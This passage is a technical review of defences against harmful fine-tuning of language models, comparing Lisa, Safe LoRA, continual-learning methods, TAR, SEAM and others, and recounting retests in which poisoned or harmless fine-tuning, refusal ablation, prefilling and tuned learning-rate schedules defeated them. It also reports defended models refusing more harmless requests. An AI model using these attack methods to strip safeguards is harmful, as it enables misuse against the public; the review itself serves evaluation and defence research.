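The squared distance, called the proximal term, penalises the model for moving far from the weights it had at the last switch, and *ρ* sets the size of the penalty. The researchers added it because alternation without it worked poorly when they spent little time on safety data. With equal time on safety data and the user's task, the harmful score (the share of answers that a moderation model flagged) fell from 51.6% to 46.0%. With a tenth of the steps on safety data, it fell only to 48.4%. The weights seemed to drift too far towards the user's task for the short safety stage to bring them back.

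The main experiment used a Llama-2-7B model that the researchers had safety-trained themselves. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, some harmful and the rest from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Lisa trained on safety data for a tenth of its steps.

| Poisoning rate | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, no defence | 34.6% | 49.1% | 51.6% | 52.5% | 53.6% |
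| Harmful score, Lisa | 34.9% | 36.6% | 40.2% | 42.6% | 43.6% |

These scores look high because the practical minimum was about 34%. The score was still 33.8% when the researchers used safety data for every step. At a poisoning rate of 10%, Lisa prevented nearly two-thirds of the added harm. Accuracy on the film reviews stayed at 94% or 95%, and training took about 8% longer than usual.

On GSM8K's school maths problems, a harder task than labelling film reviews, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 22.1% without a defence to 17.9% with Lisa, while Mistral-7B's rose from 24.3% to 28.0%. When the researchers used the proximal term without any safety data, the average harmful score was the lowest of all their variants, at 32.5%, but accuracy on the film reviews fell to 87.0%.

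### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA leaves the training alone and changes the LoRA update afterwards. For each layer, Hsu and colleagues subtract the weights of the base model from those of its safety-trained version:

*V* = *W*_safe − *W*_base

They treat *V* as the direction of safety training, although it also contains everything else the model learned after pretraining, such as how to hold a conversation. From *V* they compute

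*C* = *VV*ᵀ / ‖*V*‖

where ‖*V*‖ is the square root of the sum of *V*'s squared entries. If Δ*W* is the layer's LoRA update, they compare it with *C*Δ*W*, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Where the similarity is below a threshold *τ*, they replace Δ*W* with *C*Δ*W*. The other layers keep their original updates.

The most practical test of Safe LoRA fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 conversations to summarise, plus 100 harmful examples. The model's summaries scored 34% for overlap with reference summaries before training, 50.7% after ordinary training and 49.8% with Safe LoRA. The attack success rate was 45.5% after ordinary training and 8.8% with Safe LoRA. The defence changed only about 11% of the layers, and it removed most of the damage to the model's refusals while keeping nearly all of its improvement at summarising.

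Their test on purely harmful data is harder to interpret, because deleting the update would have given almost the same result. After they projected every LoRA layer, the model scored 1.055 for harmfulness and 6.34 for general usefulness, against 1.058 and 6.31 for the original model. The projection may have effectively deleted the update, because *C* is a fast approximation and not an exact projection. It multiplies each part of the update by *σ*²/‖*V*‖, where *σ* is the strength of *V* in that direction, so when *V* is small it shrinks the update as well as changing its direction. Only a test in which the model also learns a useful task can show whether the method removes the harm without removing the rest of the update.

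Results also depend heavily on the threshold. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) applied Safe LoRA with *τ* = 0.5 to two models fine-tuned on harmless data. Llama-3-8B's ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but Mistral-7B's rose from 69.6% to 72.4%. In a separate run on Mistral, raising *τ* from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0, and found that an off-the-shelf instruct model was not a good enough safety reference for Qwen-2. A single published threshold is therefore a poor guide to how Safe LoRA will perform on a new model.

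### Repairing the finished model

Antidote, which two of Lisa's developers helped to design in 2024, repairs a model by deleting weights. After fine-tuning, the provider runs harmful examples through the model and scores each weight by how much it contributes to the harmful answers. The provider then sets the small share of weights with the highest scores to zero. This takes one pass and no further training. It also doesn't depend on how the customer trained the model, which is useful because a high learning rate or a long run can overwhelm a defence that acts during training.

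Antidote requires choosing what share of weights to delete, just as Safe LoRA requires choosing a threshold. Deleting too few leaves the harmful behaviour in place, while deleting too many hurts performance on the task, since the same weights may contribute to both. A good test of Antidote would include a control that deletes the same number of weights at random. If the control lowers the harmful score by as much, Antidote's repair works by damaging the model in general.

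In another kind of repair, called task arithmetic, the provider subtracts the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version, then adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's weights. *SafeTune* measured the average refusal rate on harmful requests across seven benchmarks. Task arithmetic raised the rate from 77.5% to 96.7% for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on maths. For Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on code, where the damage was far worse, the rate rose from 13.6% to 68.0%, still below the original model's 78.1%.

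The maths result is higher than the original Llama-3.1-8B's 80.3%. The repaired model may simply refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. SCRUB, another repair method in the same comparison, reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero.

### Safety loss as forgetting

A model that learns one task after another tends to lose the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the study of how to prevent it. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated safety training as the first task and the user's data as the second, and adapted six continual-learning methods:

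- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds the penalty (*λ*/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ_safe)², where *θ*ᵢ is a weight, *θ*ᵢ_safe is its value after safety training, *F*ᵢ estimates how much safety depends on it, and *λ* sets the strength.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's last internal activations on the user's own data. It needs no stored safety examples.
- A-GEM keeps some safety examples and compares their gradient with that of the user's data. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part from the update.
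- Dark experience replay (DER) also keeps safety examples, along with the safety-trained model's logits on them (its raw scores for each possible next token). It penalises the squared difference between the new logits and the stored ones.
- Refresh learning replays stored safety examples and takes a small, deliberate unlearning step before each update.
- MagMax trains normally and then merges models. For each weight, it compares the change from the base model after safety training with the change after both rounds of training, and keeps the larger.

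The researchers safety-trained base models on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful, with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on GSM8K, SST-2 or Python programming, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers to three sets of harmful requests. Each cell below gives Llama-2-7B's average ASR, followed by its task score, after training on harmless data.

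| Method | GSM8K | SST-2 | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |

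All six methods lowered the ASR on every task, and the three that keep safety examples brought it below 2%. On these figures, A-GEM is at least as good as DER, with almost the same ASR and slightly better task scores.

The methods ranked differently when 10% of the user's data was harmful. Alssum and colleagues kept three of the earlier methods and compared them with SafeInstr, Lisa and Safe LoRA.

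| Method | GSM8K | SST-2 | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7% / 22.4% | 78.3% / 94.5% | 86.9% / 20.1% |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% / 21.4% | 6.4% / 94.7% | 7.2% / 19.5% |
| Lisa | 1.8% / 20.0% | 6.6% / 95.1% | 1.2% / 17.1% |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4% / 23.0% | 72.4% / 94.7% | 35.5% / 18.3% |
| DER | 2.3% / 20.8% | 5.9% / 94.3% | 1.7% / 19.5% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% / 20.6% | 15.0% / 94.6% | 6.8% / 17.7% |
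| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.3% |

The researchers judged DER the best method overall. Its ASR stayed low as they raised the poisoning rate on GSM8K to 30%, where it was 4.8%, compared with 7.1% for Lisa and 84.8% without a defence. LwF's ASR had already reached 55.6% at a rate of 20%. DER also gave the best balance on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B.

That verdict is reasonable, but DER's lead over SafeInstr, which mixes in safety examples, is small. SafeInstr's ASR was between 0.5 and 5.5 percentage points higher, and its task scores were equal or slightly better. Many of the differences in task score are too small to interpret. The GSM8K scores come from 500 questions, which gives a margin of error of more than three points, and the gap between 20.7% and 18.9% in Python is three problems out of 164. LwF's results also need checking, because five of its six figures are identical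 in the two tables even though the training data were different. This looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

The drawback is clearer for harmless requests, which the defended models refused more often. On three sets of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, the undefended models refused about 1% on average. Models defended with DER refused between 8.9% and 16.1%, depending on the task, and those defended with Lisa refused between 8.5% and 23.5%.

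### Copying the original model or teaching it to refuse

DER trains a model to behave like its earlier self, while SafeInstr trains it to give particular safe answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated these two effects in October 2026. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Every run used the same 500 stored examples (350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones) and differed only in what the model learned from them. The table gives the ASR, followed by the share of requests refused on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous.

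| Training on the stored examples | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 52.1% / 13.0% | 5.8% / 72.4% |
| None, with the same number of updates | 71.2% / 4.9% | 41.7% / 8.3% |
| Safe answers | 1.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% / 77.2% |
| Original model's logits (DER) | 46.7% / 18.1% | 4.9% / 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% / 60.5% | 1.4% / 72.3% |

Matching the logits kept each model close to its original behaviour, so Llama's ASR stayed low and Mistral's stayed high. Alssum and colleagues had just safety-trained their starting models, so in their experiment this closeness kept the models safe. DER would help a provider much less if its original model already complied with half of all harmful requests.

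Training on safe answers made both models refuse almost every harmful request, but it also made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harmless ones. Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard was already high, so it could not rise much, but on XSTest its refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless stored examples, and both kinds of training, lowered Mistral's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 11 to 15 points and raised its ASR by 1 to 6 points. The task scores did not reflect these changes and hardly differed between methods.

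The effectiveness of training-time defences varied widely in *SafeTune*'s September 2026 comparison. After fine-tuning on legal data, Llama-3.1-8B's average refusal rate was 51.9% without a defence and 93.6% with SafeGrad, which adjusts the gradients during training. But Lisa and six other defences barely beat ordinary fine-tuning and did not carry over between model families, with average refusal rates of 22% or less. Lisa's poor result is hard to reconcile with its attack success rate of 1.8% on GSM8K in *Unforgotten Safety*. The studies used different models, data and settings, and *SafeTune* ran each method only once, so the conflict may be due more to tuning than to Lisa itself. Either way, a provider can't assume that a published result will hold for its own model.

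### When the model has learned less

A defended model may look safe because the defence kept it from learning the task. The evaluator can check this by calculating how much of the task gain survives:

share of gain kept = (defended score − untouched score) / (undefended score − untouched score)

Vishnubhotla and colleagues published all three scores for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. They picked two Safe LoRA versions from the same set of runs, one for its safety and one for its accuracy.

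| Version | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 45.9% | 5.1% | – |
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% | 100% |
| Safe LoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% | 17% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% | 97% |

The safest version of Safe LoRA cut harmful answers by nearly two-thirds, to 2.5%, but it had learned very little maths and no customer would choose it. A paper that reported only the 2.5% would leave this out. The most accurate version kept almost all of the gain in maths and gave about 13 more harmful answers to 1,840 prompts than the safest version did. Safe LoRA does seem to help here, and the poor trade-off between safety and accuracy came from choosing the version by its safety score.

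In other tests, defences did worse on task accuracy. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Lisa gave Gemma-2B the lowest ASR of any method, 0.6%, but the model scored only 21.0% on GSM8K, compared with 30.4% without a defence and 32.6% with DER. When Huang and colleagues tested EWC on SST-2 with 10% harmful data, its harmful score of 41.8% was close to Lisa's, but its accuracy was 11.6%. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form.

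### Designing the test

Every method should start from the same model and get the same task data, safety examples and number of weight updates. The undefended run needs that number of updates too, or a difference in training length could be mistaken for an effect of the defence. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado checked this with a matched control, which changed the average attack success rate by at most 3.3 points, so they could attribute the much larger gaps to the defences.

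The evaluator should also put equal effort into finding good thresholds and penalties for each defence. They should choose each setting by task performance, as a customer would, and publish the results for the other settings so that readers can see the trade-off.

Testing at poisoning rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% would have revealed LwF's collapse, which a test at 10% alone missed. Alssum and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed, so a higher rate also meant less task data, and even the undefended model's maths score fell. Adding harmful examples to a fixed set of task examples avoids mixing the effect of poisoning with that of having less task data. With three defences, an undefended baseline, four poisoning rates and three seeds, the test takes 48 training runs for each task.

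For each run, the evaluator should report:

| Measure | Compare with |
|---|---|
| ASR on harmful requests | The untouched model and the undefended run |
| Share of the task gain kept | 100%, the undefended run's value |
| Harmless requests refused | The untouched model and the undefended run |

In the last row, Llama-3-8B with Safe LoRA refused 43.7% of OR-Bench-Hard requests, compared with 11.1% for the undefended model and 72.4% for the original model. Whether that refusal rate counts as a drawback depends on which of the other two models the customer would otherwise use.

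Defences also need testing under repeated fine-tuning, because customers may fine-tune the same model more than once. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's undefended runs, Llama's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending only on the order of the three tasks. General benchmarks can also miss damage in the customer's own field. *SafeTune* describes a credit-risk model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate fell by only 4 points on general benchmarks but dropped to zero on adversarial requests about fair lending.

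Finally, a customer who knows which defence the provider uses can choose training data to get around it. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for Safe LoRA, but none of the comparisons above measured it. To test this, the provider can describe the defence to a separate team and let them choose the training data, within the limits the service sets for customers. The team's harmful examples must be new to the people who tuned the defence, because a defence that works only on examples they have already seen would not protect customers.

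## Testing defences built into open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the only protection left against harmful fine-tuning is whatever the developer built into them before release. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences and often report good results, but outsiders who repeat the tests often get bad ones. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result from outside testers is several hundred.

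### TAR: training against simulated attacks

The main version of TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), as *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes it, is meant to stop a model from answering questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, even after an attacker fine-tunes it on text about those subjects. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, which trains the model so that its internal activations on hazardous text match random vectors. This step alone is easy to undo. The developer then repeats the following loop 750 times:

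1. Fine-tune a copy of the current weights *θ* on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how much hazardous knowledge the attacked copy shows.
3. Adjust *θ* so that the same attack would recover less, while preserving the model's behaviour on harmless text.

The loop minimises

*λ*₁ × E[*L*_TR(attack(*θ*))] + *λ*₂ × *L*_retain(*θ*)

where E is the average over simulated attacks, *L*_TR is low when the attacked copy is still safe, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the two goals. *L*_retain is the usual training loss on harmless text plus a penalty, the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and the activations it had before the loop began.

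Step 3 is difficult because *θ* affects the attacked copy through 64 successive updates. TAR's developers simplify it by treating the attack as a fixed shift, attack(*θ*) = *θ* + Δ. They calculate the gradient at the shifted weights and apply it to *θ* as if it had been calculated at *θ*.

The results depended heavily on the choice of *L*_TR. When the developers maximised the attacker's training loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attack proceeded as usual. It worked better to maximise entropy, which makes the attacked copy's predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible. The simulated attacker then made little progress at any of its 64 steps.

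In the developers' own tests, TAR cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 70.5% to 28.1%. Accuracy averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 61.3% for the best of the other methods. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three weapons fields. The developers reported that LoRA attacks and some unfamiliar learning rates could weaken the protection. A second version of TAR, which protects refusals instead of removing knowledge, was much less effective. Its attack success rate (ASR) averaged 63.9% across five attacks, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

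### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

SEAM lets the attacker train, but tries to make that training ruin the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe its training objective, which in simplified notation is to minimise

−log ℓ(harmful answers) + cos(*g*_harm, *g*_benign) + *λ* × ℓ(refusals)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the given text, and *g*_harm and *g*_benign are the gradients for harmful and harmless answers. The first term makes harmful answers less likely. The middle term is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, and minimising it makes them point in opposite directions. The last term keeps refusals likely.

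The approximation that He and colleagues used to find risky training examples implies that, when the gradients for harmful answers and harmless text are opposed, each small step towards harmful answers should raise the loss on harmless text and make the model worse at everything else. But the approximation applies only to a small step from the released weights. The gradients change as the weights change, and the method cannot keep them opposed once the attacker controls the training.

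### Filtering the pretraining data

TAR and SEAM both start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters the pretraining data so that the model never sees that material. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls this the biggest leap in progress so far and says the method depends on a classifier that identifies dangerous text.

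Removing refusals from a model trained on filtered data should gain an attacker little, so the attacker has to teach the model the missing subject, which takes suitable documents as well as computing. The developer has to decide what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training, and can't add the protection to a finished model. The classifier that filters the data will also mistakenly keep some dangerous documents and discard some ordinary science.

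Filtering does not affect the model's ability to use information it is given. Someone who puts the missing information into the prompt, or connects the model to a search tool, may still get help with applying it. A test of a filtered model should therefore include a condition with the information in the prompt, and report that result separately. The four retests below were all of defences added after pretraining, so they are not evidence for or against filtering.

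### Small changes that overturned published results

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues retested TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the weights each defence's developers had released and mostly kept to the kinds of attack those developers claimed to cover, but changed details of the test.

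| Change to the test | RepNoise | TAR (biology version) |
|---|---|---|
| Five random seeds | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model | Three attacks that had failed or half succeeded each reached over 60% accuracy in their best run |
| A standard training program instead of the developers' own | As vulnerable as the undefended model | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
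| A different learning-rate schedule | Not reported | The attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time |
| Questions in the model's normal chat format, with no attack | Not reported | Accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% (first release only) |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data only | 100 examples restored much of the harmful behaviour | Accuracy largely recovered |

The originally published figures fell within the range of the five new runs, so they were genuine results. But RepNoise's test code had switched off shuffling of the training data, so the attack gave the same result every time and nobody could see how much it might vary. A more basic flaw was that about 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data the developers used to train the defence and to attack it. Training the defence on these questions may have made it look stronger, while attacking with them may have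 made it look weaker, so the direction of the error is hard to guess.

A benchmark can make a model appear to lack knowledge it still has. The first TAR model scored no better than chance under the usual method, which looks only at the first token of the answer. When asked the same questions in a chat, it wrote longer answers, and people and GPT-4o found the correct choice in more than 45% of them. TAR's developers later released a second model without this weakness.

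Fine-tuning on harmless data gave stronger evidence against the idea behind both defences. When the researchers trained the second TAR model on text that contained none of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost, its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions still largely recovered. The text can't have taught the model those answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. TAR's protection seems to have come partly from instability in the first few training updates, which damaged the model before the attack could make progress.

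TAR's developers had themselves reported that LoRA fine-tuning broke the defence. But in the version of their study that Qi and colleagues examined, only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, so they barely affected the average. Twenty of the 28 were the same basic attack on the same dataset with different settings. In that version, the developers claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas in the current one they claim hundreds.

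The retest also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The table compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after its developers applied the second version of TAR.

| Test | No defence | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
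| The 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments | 4.3% | 18.8% |

TAR's developers had measured how much ability this version had lost with MMLU, where a model only has to pick a letter. On tests that require written answers, the TAR model often produced nonsense, as it did when asked harmless questions about basic biology. It also complied with more harmful requests than the original model, probably because the extra training had eroded its refusals.

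### TamperBench's defended models

TamperBench searches a wide range of settings for every model, which addresses the narrow choice of attacks that undermined the earlier tests. Hossain and colleagues tested five published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different defence, and found partial improvements in only two. A defence called CRL, which trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless content apart, lowered average harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. It made almost no difference to malicious attacks, where worst-case harmfulness was 0.87 with CRL and 0.88 without it.

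TAR reduced the worst case by 0.12, the best result of the five. But the model's MMLU-Pro score had already fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. About 8 percentage points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Because StrongREJECT also reflects competence, some of TAR's apparent safety probably comes from this loss of ability.

The researchers also rebuilt seven defences with the settings recommended in the original papers and applied each to three models, for a total of 21 defended models.

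| Defence | Result after malicious attacks |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Average harmfulness of at least 0.70 on the Llama models, although MMLU-Pro had already fallen to between 0.07 and 0.09 |
| TAR | Average harmfulness down from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two models |

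CTRL and T-Vaccine left the Llama models scoring below chance on MMLU-Pro, so those models were nearly useless before anyone attacked them.

A defence's recommended settings may not suit a new model, so Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR. Booster trains a model so that one simulated step of harmful training lowers the loss on harmful answers as little as possible. The researchers tuned both defences against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data, and then searched again for the strongest attack on each tuned model.

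Tuning the defences reduced harmfulness under the weakened attack. With Booster, it fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. With the TAR variant, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the tuned defences also reduced the model's general ability less than the untuned ones did. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version.

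### Attacks without fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM are both designed to resist attackers who train the model. Kuo and colleagues tested two attacks that involve no training: refusal ablation and prefilling, which fixes the opening words of the model's answer. The table gives the ASR for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of harmful requests.

| Test set | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal ablation |
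|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results, which include smaller models, as a rise in compliance from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The starting figure is not quite right, because the TAR model complied with 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack.

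The figures for refusal ablation also depend on how many variants of the attack are tried. The researchers ran 96 and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With a single variant, chosen in advance on other requests, the ASR for SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. An attacker who holds the weights can run many variants, so the figures from all 96 are a reasonable worst case, though the attacker would still have to pick out the useful answers.

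SEAM clearly fails this test. TAR's result is harder to judge because the paper gives two values per benchmark for what should be the same experiment (62% and 68% on AdvBench, 33% and 77% on HarmBench). TAR's lower rates also came with a large loss of ability. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU before the attack, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model.

Kuo and colleagues also attacked five defences with harmful fine-tuning. The ASR on BeaverTails was 76.6% for the undefended model, 50.4% with TAR, and between 56.8% and 75.8% with SEAM, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster. Their own defence, which simulates refusal ablation during training, reduced the success of refusal ablation from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. A defence trained against one class of attack may not protect against another, so a test needs both kinds of attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*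 makes the same case, because people who run a model themselves need far fewer resources to manipulate its prompts or internal representations than to retrain it.

### Continuing the attack

To find a common reason for these failures, *A Few Steps Further* sorts 15 defences by the loss their developers minimise. It finds that each one protects the model against only a limited version of the attacker. Vaccine and several others prepare the model for small disturbances to its weights or activations. RepNoise scrambles the activations that harmful requests produce during training. TAR and Booster prepare for a short simulated attack, and SEAM relies on harmful and harmless gradients opposing each other. A long enough attack can move the weights outside the region that any of these losses covered.

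The researchers applied six defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run. They attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, though the smallest increase was only 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model, so the attacker usually needed no extra time.

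Some attacks also damaged the model. A defence called VAA gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily. After an attack on Qwen3-8B with this defence, the model had a harmfulness score of 0.241, but its accuracy on general questions fell from 0.455 to 0.255. The defence therefore made the attack less useful, which the harmfulness score alone would not show.

VAA on the model Zephyr-7B was the one clear exception, as the model's harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. Before any attack, however, the defended model had an accuracy of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one, a loss of 36%. A developer would have to decide whether to publish a model weakened this much. The researchers can't say whether the protection would survive a longer attack.

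The study's conclusion is limited because the six defences tested did not include TAR, SEAM or any defence that works like RepNoise. The study also used only one seed per run and the same dataset for all the attacks. Since other seeds were enough to break TAR and RepNoise, a wider search might well have produced worse results for the defences, including for VAA on Zephyr.

### Defences meant for weaker attackers

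Several defences in these retests were not meant to stop a determined attacker with unlimited time. Their developers can argue that testing them against such an attacker is unfair, and TamperBench partly supports this. Booster's score of 0.07 on Qwen3-8B is a success against short attacks with few harmful examples. Qi and colleagues also accept that a safeguard that only prevents accidental damage would be useful.

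A defence built to resist harmful data still has to be tested on harmless data. RepNoise failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, so such a defence doesn't necessarily protect a careless but honest user. A fine-tuning provider can screen out most harmful examples and limit the length of training, but nobody can enforce a limit such as 64 steps on someone who has downloaded the model. Defences such as Booster therefore probably suit a fine-tuning service better than a public release.

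### The value of raising the cost

A defence that only makes an attack more expensive may still deter some people. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once attackers have AI models that can help with the engineering, adding expense is largely all that tamper resistance does. It describes the present barriers as "frighteningly low".

Qi and colleagues estimate that one of their successful attacks on the TAR defence took about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would finish these in about 40 minutes. If a defence made the attack take ten times as long, it would still need only six to seven hours, which would hardly deter a serious attacker. The attack also has to succeed only once, since the altered weights are as easy to copy and share as the originals.

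Making an attack harder could matter more if the attacker needed expert knowledge or hard-to-find documents rather than more computing. To show that a defence makes an attack harder, its developer should run the same attack on the undefended model and report how much longer the defended one took to reach the same harmfulness at the same level of ability. By that measure, most of the defended models in *A Few Steps Further* gained very little.

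### Removing knowledge and training refusal

Refusal training hides a model's knowledge, so removing that knowledge should in principle give much stronger protection. After their tests, Kuo and colleagues argue that truly robust safety will require defences that eliminate harmful knowledge. It is hard to show that a method has done this. TAR and RepNoise were both supposed to remove information, but models defended with each recovered it after training on harmless data. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* also reports that tampering restored most of the biology knowledge one model had unlearned.

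To test any claim that knowledge of a subject has been removed from a model, Qi and colleagues propose asking the same questions in several formats and fine-tuning the model on data unrelated to that subject. If accuracy rises in either case, the model still had the knowledge.

Pretraining-data filtering should be more likely to pass these checks, because a model can't recover what it never learned. Its success in practice depends on what the classifier missed and how much the model can infer from ordinary science. Filtered models therefore need the same checks, plus a long attack that tries to teach them the missing subject.

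### Attacks designed for the defence

A real attacker can read the paper that describes a defence and design an attack on its weak point, which a standard set of attacks does not do. Researchers call such an attack adaptive. The idea comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences published at leading conferences, even though the defences' developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

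TamperBench's sweeps are therefore a minimum test. They can show that a defence fails, but a defence that passes them has not yet been tested against an attack designed for it. Qi and colleagues ran such an attack on TAR, using a learning-rate schedule they chose after studying how TAR worked.

Newer defences come with broader tests. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents Patcher, which was trained against stronger simulated attacks than earlier defences were. Its developers tried four categories of adaptive attack, including changes to the training settings and to the attacker's loss, and found that Patcher kept its lead over other methods as the number of harmful fine-tuning steps increased. They also suggest that general instruction data may interfere with the protection more than maths data does, and that training against attackers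 with other learning rates and optimisers could improve it. These admissions are useful but, like TAR's first results, they come from the defence's own developers.

### What a durability claim should state

A claim about a model's safeguards should be as specific as a safe's burglary rating. As Qi and colleagues point out, a safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, and does not imply that the safe is unbreakable.

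| Part of the claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| Attack types | Results for full fine-tuning, LoRA, harmless data and attacks without training, and a list of the attacks that nobody tried |
| Steps | The length of the longest attack, and whether harmfulness was still rising when it ended |
| Data | The number and share of harmful examples, and any overlap with the data used to train the defence |
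| Size of the sweep | The number of settings and seeds tried for each attack, with the worst result as well as the average |
| Ability retained | Scores before and after the attack, next to those of the undefended model, with at least one test that needs written answers |
| Independent retesting | Who repeated the tests, whether they designed attacks for this defence, and what they found |

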